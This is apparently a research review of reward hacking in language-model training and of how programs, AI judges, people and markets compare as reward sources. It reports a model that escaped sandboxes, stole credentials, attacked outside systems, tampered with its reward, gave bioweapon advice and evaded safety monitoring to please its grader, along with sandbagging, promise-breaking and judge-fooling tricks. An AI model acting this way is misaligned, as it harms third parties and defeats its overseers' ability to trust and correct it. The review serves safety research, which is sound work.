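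Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its misconduct went beyond coding shortcuts. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat.

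Some of the simulations copied real incidents. In one based on the UK test, Hacker-Opus's instructions stated that it was connected to the real internet and that no outside system was in scope, but it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it received notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, but Hacker-Opus went ahead with an attack. The starting version of the model never carried out an unauthorized attack in these simulations.

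Yet the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not raise its score. Anthropic found no evidence that it acted to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current episode. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader.

This differs from the November 2025 study, in which the model sabotaged safety research. That model seemed to have acquired a bad character, whereas Hacker-Opus acted more like a test-taker who would do anything for a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* defines a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward on the current episode, and contrasts it with one that might want to be deployed regardless of reward. The distinction matters for safety because only the second has a lasting reason to protect its position. But Hacker-Opus shows how much harm a model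 can do within one episode. The problem is also hard to notice because the model behaved well elsewhere, and the researchers found that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of anything wrong.

Anthropic chose hackable environments, so the experiment can't show how a model would turn out if only a few of its training environments had loopholes. If the halving seen in the earlier study holds more generally, the effect would be weaker in that case, though perhaps not absent. Comparing the model with its starting version also can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much further reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny separate the two effects better by using a control trained on repaired versions of the same tasks, but they tested a smaller model and trained for only 24 steps.

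Anthropic considers reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor behind the recent security incidents, but it could not identify a single root cause when it investigated its own models' incidents. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it suspects that changes to the training environments are responsible. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data.

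### Measuring how much a model follows its grader

Anthropic inferred Hacker-Opus's motives from its actions and written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues use a method that changes a model's beliefs about its grader and doesn't depend on the model writing down its motives.

The researchers give the model a new belief by training it on synthetic articles, papers and textbook passages written as if the belief were true. Stating the belief in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Training in only one belief would still leave the model's motive unclear. If documents about a grader that likes list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) lead a model to use more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them, or it may just have them in mind.

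The solution is to set the grader against someone else and to train two copies of the model. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the documents for the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where f is a feature of the output and ¬f is its opposite. G_f means that the grader rewards f, and D_¬f means that the other authority prefers the opposite. Each rate is how often that copy's output has the feature.

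If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both authorities might still use comprehensions 60% of the time in each copy, for a gap of zero. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training. On questions of coding style, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. It also grew when more was at stake. In one scenario, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not complete the task without it. With documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership demanded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The gap was therefore 78 points, compared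 with 16 for an earlier checkpoint (40% and 24%).

The late checkpoint often chose what it believed would be rewarded over what it believed its developers wanted, which goes against the strongest reading of Turner's argument. It doesn't contradict the mechanism Turner describes, in which training strengthens whatever thinking produced the reward, because in this run that thinking apparently included thinking about graders.

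The method depends on beliefs that the researchers instilled in the model, and Jose and Stastny give a reason to be cautious about relying on such beliefs. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes, hoping this would work like an inoculation prompt. The model came to describe cheating favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model can therefore express an instilled belief without generalizing from later training as if it held that belief.

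That problem is less serious for the grader gap, which measures behavior directly and involves no further reward training after the documents. If the gap grew only because late checkpoints absorbed documents better, it should also have grown when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. Those gaps stayed comparatively flat. The method also produced the expected results on models whose leanings were known. Redwood Research had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B to hack its rewards, and its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly had a gap of only 15, against 2 for the ordinary model.

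These may be the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, since both sets started from the same two systems. If so, a model can pass tests of wider misconduct even though its behavior depends heavily on what it predicts its grader will reward. Passing such tests would then be weak evidence that learning to game the reward had not changed the model's conduct in other tasks.

### Whether safety training removes the tendency

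None of the o3 checkpoints had gone through safety training, so their results alone are weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. The 33-point gap for the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B, a fully trained and released model, suggests that some of the tendency can remain after training is finished.

More direct evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), in which OpenAI studied o3's reasoning before and after safety training. "Metagaming" is reasoning about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario itself. It is broader than reward-seeking, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it.

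| Scenario | Episodes with metagaming, before → after | Episodes with misconduct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid a penalty | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Facing an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The large improvement in the first row may mean that the model started behaving well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish the two. In the other two rows, a lot of metagaming clearly remained after safety training.

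The same investigation gives some reason to doubt that rewarded cheating is the cause. During the part of training that OpenAI studied, the model came to write that it was probably in an alignment test in 20.6% of such tests, up from 2%. Metagaming also rose more broadly, including on difficult engineering tasks. But OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking over this period. It also never saw the model adopt a villainous persona, and it found no misconduct on two of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study.

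A model can apparently learn to pay attention to its grader without being rewarded for many cheats, perhaps because working out what a task's author will check also helps with honest work. (OpenAI may also have missed some cheating, since METR later caught the released o3 cheating on some tasks.) Fixing every loophole would remove the incentive for the conduct seen in Hacker-Opus, but might not stop a model from learning to think about how it will be scored.

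Some researchers would therefore shape a model's values before reinforcement learning begins. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* proposes giving the model robust values that aren't centered on reward. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes choosing in advance which motive for cheating is most prominent, so that any rewarded cheating strengthens a less dangerous motive.

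Jose and Stastny tried roughly this with their documents, and it failed. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences did have the intended effect once the model learned to cheat. It may be easier for documents to create a new association than to undo an old one. Both results come from one model and far less text than a developer could use.

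### Rewards from people, judges and markets

Almost all of this evidence comes from coding and similar tasks whose results can be checked. Yudelson and Ivanov found that even the habit of cheating carried over only to a limited extent from software engineering to other work.

The most relevant exception is School of Reward Hacks, in which models learned by imitating low-stakes examples of gaming, many unrelated to computers, rather than from a score given by a person or judge. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models also gamed new tasks, and some but not all of them became misaligned in other ways. Sheshadri's model, which exploited biases it had never practised exploiting, is also evidence that learning one form of gaming can lead to others, but not that it leads to sabotage or attacks.

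Studies of judged and market rewards have mostly looked for gaming within the trained task. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models increasingly exploited a weak judge as they trained on medical and science questions. The models acting as sellers and candidates in *Moloch's Bargain* often made more misleading claims, but in the same kinds of messages they had practised. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* comes closest to extending the work on inoculation. It compared inoculation prompting with penalties as ways to reduce the gaming itself, using a 4-billion-parameter model in a coding task and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery.

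Whether gaming human or AI raters would also change a model's conduct in other tasks probably depends on which explanation of the spread is right. If cheating damages a model's character because the model regards it as wrong, then padding an answer with headings should do less damage than faking a test result, while inventing a death toll to win readers could do as much or more. Human and AI raters might therefore do less damage than a hackable test suite when they reward length or a cheerful tone, but more when they reward convincing lies.

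If the model instead learns to pursue its score, it matters whether it can form a clear idea of who is scoring it. An AI judge with stable preferences makes this easy. In Kenton's experiment, nearly all of the policy's answers eventually included comments written as if they came from the judge. A market has no single grader to please, and predicting what buyers will pay for is part of a seller's job, so reward-seeking would be harder to distinguish from competence there.

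The measurement would also have to change when users supply the reward, because the grader and the user are then the same person and researchers can't set one against the other. They could still set users' approval against the developer's instructions. For example, they could train one copy of a chatbot on documents in which users reward flattery and the developer demands candor, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped.

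Inoculation prompting would also be harder to use. It gives the model permission to cheat in order to limit what the model learns from cheating. This does little harm when the model is only gaming a test suite in a closed environment, but a developer who trained on live users or real sales would be telling the model that it may mislead people who are relying on it.

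## What a fair comparison between reward sources requires

Writers on reinforcement learning often rank reward sources. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls trained reward models "most susceptible to hacking", compared with fixed rules and AI judges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program if possible, partly because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward. These rankings may be right, but they don't specify what "safer" means or whether the sources were compared on the same test.

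### Four meanings of "safer"

One reward source can be safer than another because models game it less often, or because the gaming does less harm, is easier to notice, or has less effect on the model's behavior elsewhere. A source can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Similar rates of gaming can involve very different harm. Meta's chatbot said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, while the simulated therapy chatbot learned to target the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement. The effect of gaming on other conduct can also vary independently of how often it happens. Jose and Stastny found that permission to cheat largely prevented wider misconduct but not the cheating itself.

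Frequency and visibility are easy to confuse. Suppose a model games source A in 5% of episodes and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, while it games source B in 2% of episodes and a monitor catches 10%. If g is the rate of gaming and d is the share caught, the share of episodes with unseen gaming is

$$u = g(1 - d)$$

This gives 0.5% for A and 1.8% for B. A developer who looked only at the monitors' records would conclude the opposite, because the monitors would catch gaming in 4.5% of episodes for A and only 0.2% for B. The developer could find the difference by auditing episodes that the monitors didn't flag. In a random sample of 500 such episodes from each source, a perfect auditor would find about 3 cases of gaming for A and 9 for B.

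The unseen share is the right figure only if the developer removes the caught episodes before the model learns from them. If nobody reads the flags until training ends, all the gaming counts and A is worse. If a flag lowers the reward, the policy may learn to evade the monitor, as it did in Ward's arithmetic puzzles.

Gaming is usually easier to catch in code than in conversation, because a deleted test leaves a record and anyone can rerun the program. But detection also varies within coding. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, an AI detector of cheating by coding agents scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0 to 0.4 on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

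For other kinds of work, it may be unclear what counts as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) had two AI models judge answers to medical questions. The judges' scores for reward hacking had correlations of 0.00 and −0.12 on the two models tested, so they agreed very little about which answers were hacks. A published gaming rate for such answers could depend mostly on which judge scored them.

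### What to hold equal

The task is the most common confound. Developers use programs to check code and human raters to judge conversations, so comparing gaming in code with gaming in chat mixes the effect of the reward source with that of the task. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that verifiable rewards require a verifiable task, and that this requirement was one reason for choosing most of its examples. The experience it reports therefore provides little evidence about how a program would compare with a human rater at judging, say, advice to a grieving friend.

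The runs must also start from the same model, since two models with equal scores can gain very different amounts from the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the OLMo model that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems beforehand. With the same correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Earlier reinforcement learning can also affect the result, since a model may already have learned to cheat. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoided this by choosing models released before training on verifiable rewards became standard.

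A result from one family of models may not apply to others. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one study they reviewed, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two Qwen models then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four, including a Llama model, hacked little or not at all.

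The amount of training can reverse a comparison. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compared rules with AI verifiers for mathematics, the reward from one AI verifier diverged from true correctness only around step 450. A comparison that stopped at step 300 would not have shown the problem. Runs with the same number of steps can also take different amounts of time. Adding an AI verifier to a rule improved results by 2.3 points in that study but took 25.7% more training time, which a developer could have used for more steps with the rule alone.

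A fair comparison has to account for access to the grader, because a model that can read its tests has an advantage over one that can't read its rater's instructions. It also has to account for repair effort, since comparing a repaired test suite with an unrepaired judge would mostly measure the repairs. Gupta and Joshi describe one project in which hardening the graders cut exploits by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8%, and another that repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. AI judges can improve too. Training one judge on known tricks reduced its wrong acceptances during a policy's training from an average of 655 to 42, although new tricks still worked against it.

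Pan and colleagues add to this list the learning algorithm, how developers select and label data, and how they sample the model's answers.

### Experiments that change one thing

Some experiments hold nearly everything equal. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and introduced one kind of error at a time.

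| Error added to the checker | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flipped some verdicts at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Rose, then stalled |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Rose, then stalled |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Collapsed |

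According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. A model can add "Certainly" to a correct solution without spoiling it. To exploit the "python" error, the model learned to write code it never ran and make up the output. The checker's error rate at the start did not predict the result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a stall.

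*Which Loopholes Get Found?* kept the problems and the starting model the same and changed the AI judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model almost never wrote these, so the researchers first taught it to do so occasionally. They then predicted which trick would spread first by calculating each trick's exposure, the expected number of times per step that it would earn a reward:

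$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A trick's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of answers per step (256), p is the share of answers that use the trick, and f is how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of answers are a lone "{", the exposure is 3.2 with a judge that accepts it 63% of the time and 0.7 with one that accepts it 13% of the time. In the main experiment, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took off. In all 12 runs where the model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest exposure took off first.

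The 63% and 13% come from two real judges, a specially trained verifier and the model its developers trained it from. The verifier was more accurate on a fixed set of answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But on hard problems the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one of three, so a developer who chose the judge by accuracy would have picked the one that was easier to game.

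The same study shows why task difficulty has to match. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

Studies that compare programs with AI verifiers don't give a single ranking, even within mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based programs often rejected correct answers, while AI verifiers were more accurate in fixed tests but easier to game during training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong AI verifier mattered a great deal when answers were harder to check. The choice of verifier apparently made little difference on competition problems, many of which have a single number as their answer.

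Changing the loophole also makes comparison harder, because scores on different tasks may not be comparable. Take the gap between observed and hidden reward in the puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao used. In the tomato puzzle, the highest possible scores are about 55 observed and 15 hidden, so the two rewards aren't on the same scale. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini's hidden reward was higher than its observed reward (12.7 against 9.4), although the researchers show it stepping back and forth between two squares to collect points. Counting the exploit directly would be more reliable than subtracting one score from the other.

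Nobody appears to have trained one model on one task with all five kinds of reward source. Bug fixing would be a suitable task. The score could come from tests, programmers' ratings, an AI judge, the number of failures after release, or the price a customer pays for the fix. Each version of the model would start from the same checkpoint and get the same budget for training and repairs. Programmers who had no part in the scoring would then examine a random sample of fixes from each version.

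An AI judge would be a risky substitute for those programmers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against one judge also fooled the supposedly better judge that the researchers used to evaluate it.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

Developers need these comparisons because a model's benchmark scores can rise substantially even when its training rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

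Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token at 80% probability can gain 16 percentage points, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. This model often wrote its reasoning as computer code without running it, and answers written this way tended to be better. Their share rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2, which lacked such a useful habit.

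Other researchers suspected that the test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training with spurious rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers.

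The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the prompt's format had made the untrained model look weaker than it was, so part of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized results. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt.

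Memorization and clipping probably don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to teach a model much by itself. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

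Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Both had learned from the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, so the difference must lie in the models themselves. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were newly generated. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

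The cause is still in dispute, but correcting a comparison is fairly simple. The general-audience summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as a control. On MATH-500, such a control would reduce the improvement credited to correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using problems written after the model's training cutoff and measuring the grader's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

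### Whether combined rewards are safer

Combining reward sources can make gaming harder or easier, depending on whether an answer must satisfy all of them or only one. Suppose two graders each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, and their errors are independent. If an answer must satisfy both, only 1% of bad answers get through. If it must satisfy only one, 19% do. However, requiring both also rejects more good answers. If each grader wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, the pair rejects 19%.

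Many rewards that combine two sources don't require a response to satisfy both. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common design that adds a reward for the right format to a reward for the right answer, so a model can earn some reward for formatting even when its answer is wrong. Adding a source can even make the combined reward worse. OpenAI believes this happened with GPT-4o, when user ratings helped weaken the signal that had restrained the model's sycophancy.

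*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a stricter design, in which an AI judge can add a bonus only if a program has already found that the answer follows the instructions:

$$r = r_{\text{program}} + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{program}} > 0 \text{ and } s_{\text{judge}} > \tau]$$

Here s is the judge's score, τ is the score needed for the bonus, and α is the size of the bonus. If the program gives 1 and α is 0.5, a good answer that follows the instructions earns 1.5. This rule protects against charming answers that break the instructions, which earn nothing, but not against poor answers that satisfy the program, which still earn 1.

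In the experiment, the judge's reward generally produced the highest scores for response quality, but the researchers measured quality with the same prompt they used for the judge. Their own method, which uses no judge, did better on 10 of 11 measures with one model and 7 of 11 with another.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

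$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the panel was worth about two independent votes on a separate test of preferences as well.

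Sources of different kinds should share fewer errors than nine language models do. For example, a program that compares final answers would never accept a lone "{", even if an AI judge often did. But errors that are independent in ordinary outputs may not stay independent under training. A model could exploit two unrelated weaknesses with one output by writing code that passes only the given tests and describing it confidently enough to convince a judge.

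Combinations that include a reliable check have worked well in some experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a model's most common answer only if a proof in Lean supports it. Across nine benchmarks, it did almost as well as training on the correct answers (35.40 against 35.56). Using a reliable check only occasionally is less effective. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse took one at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.
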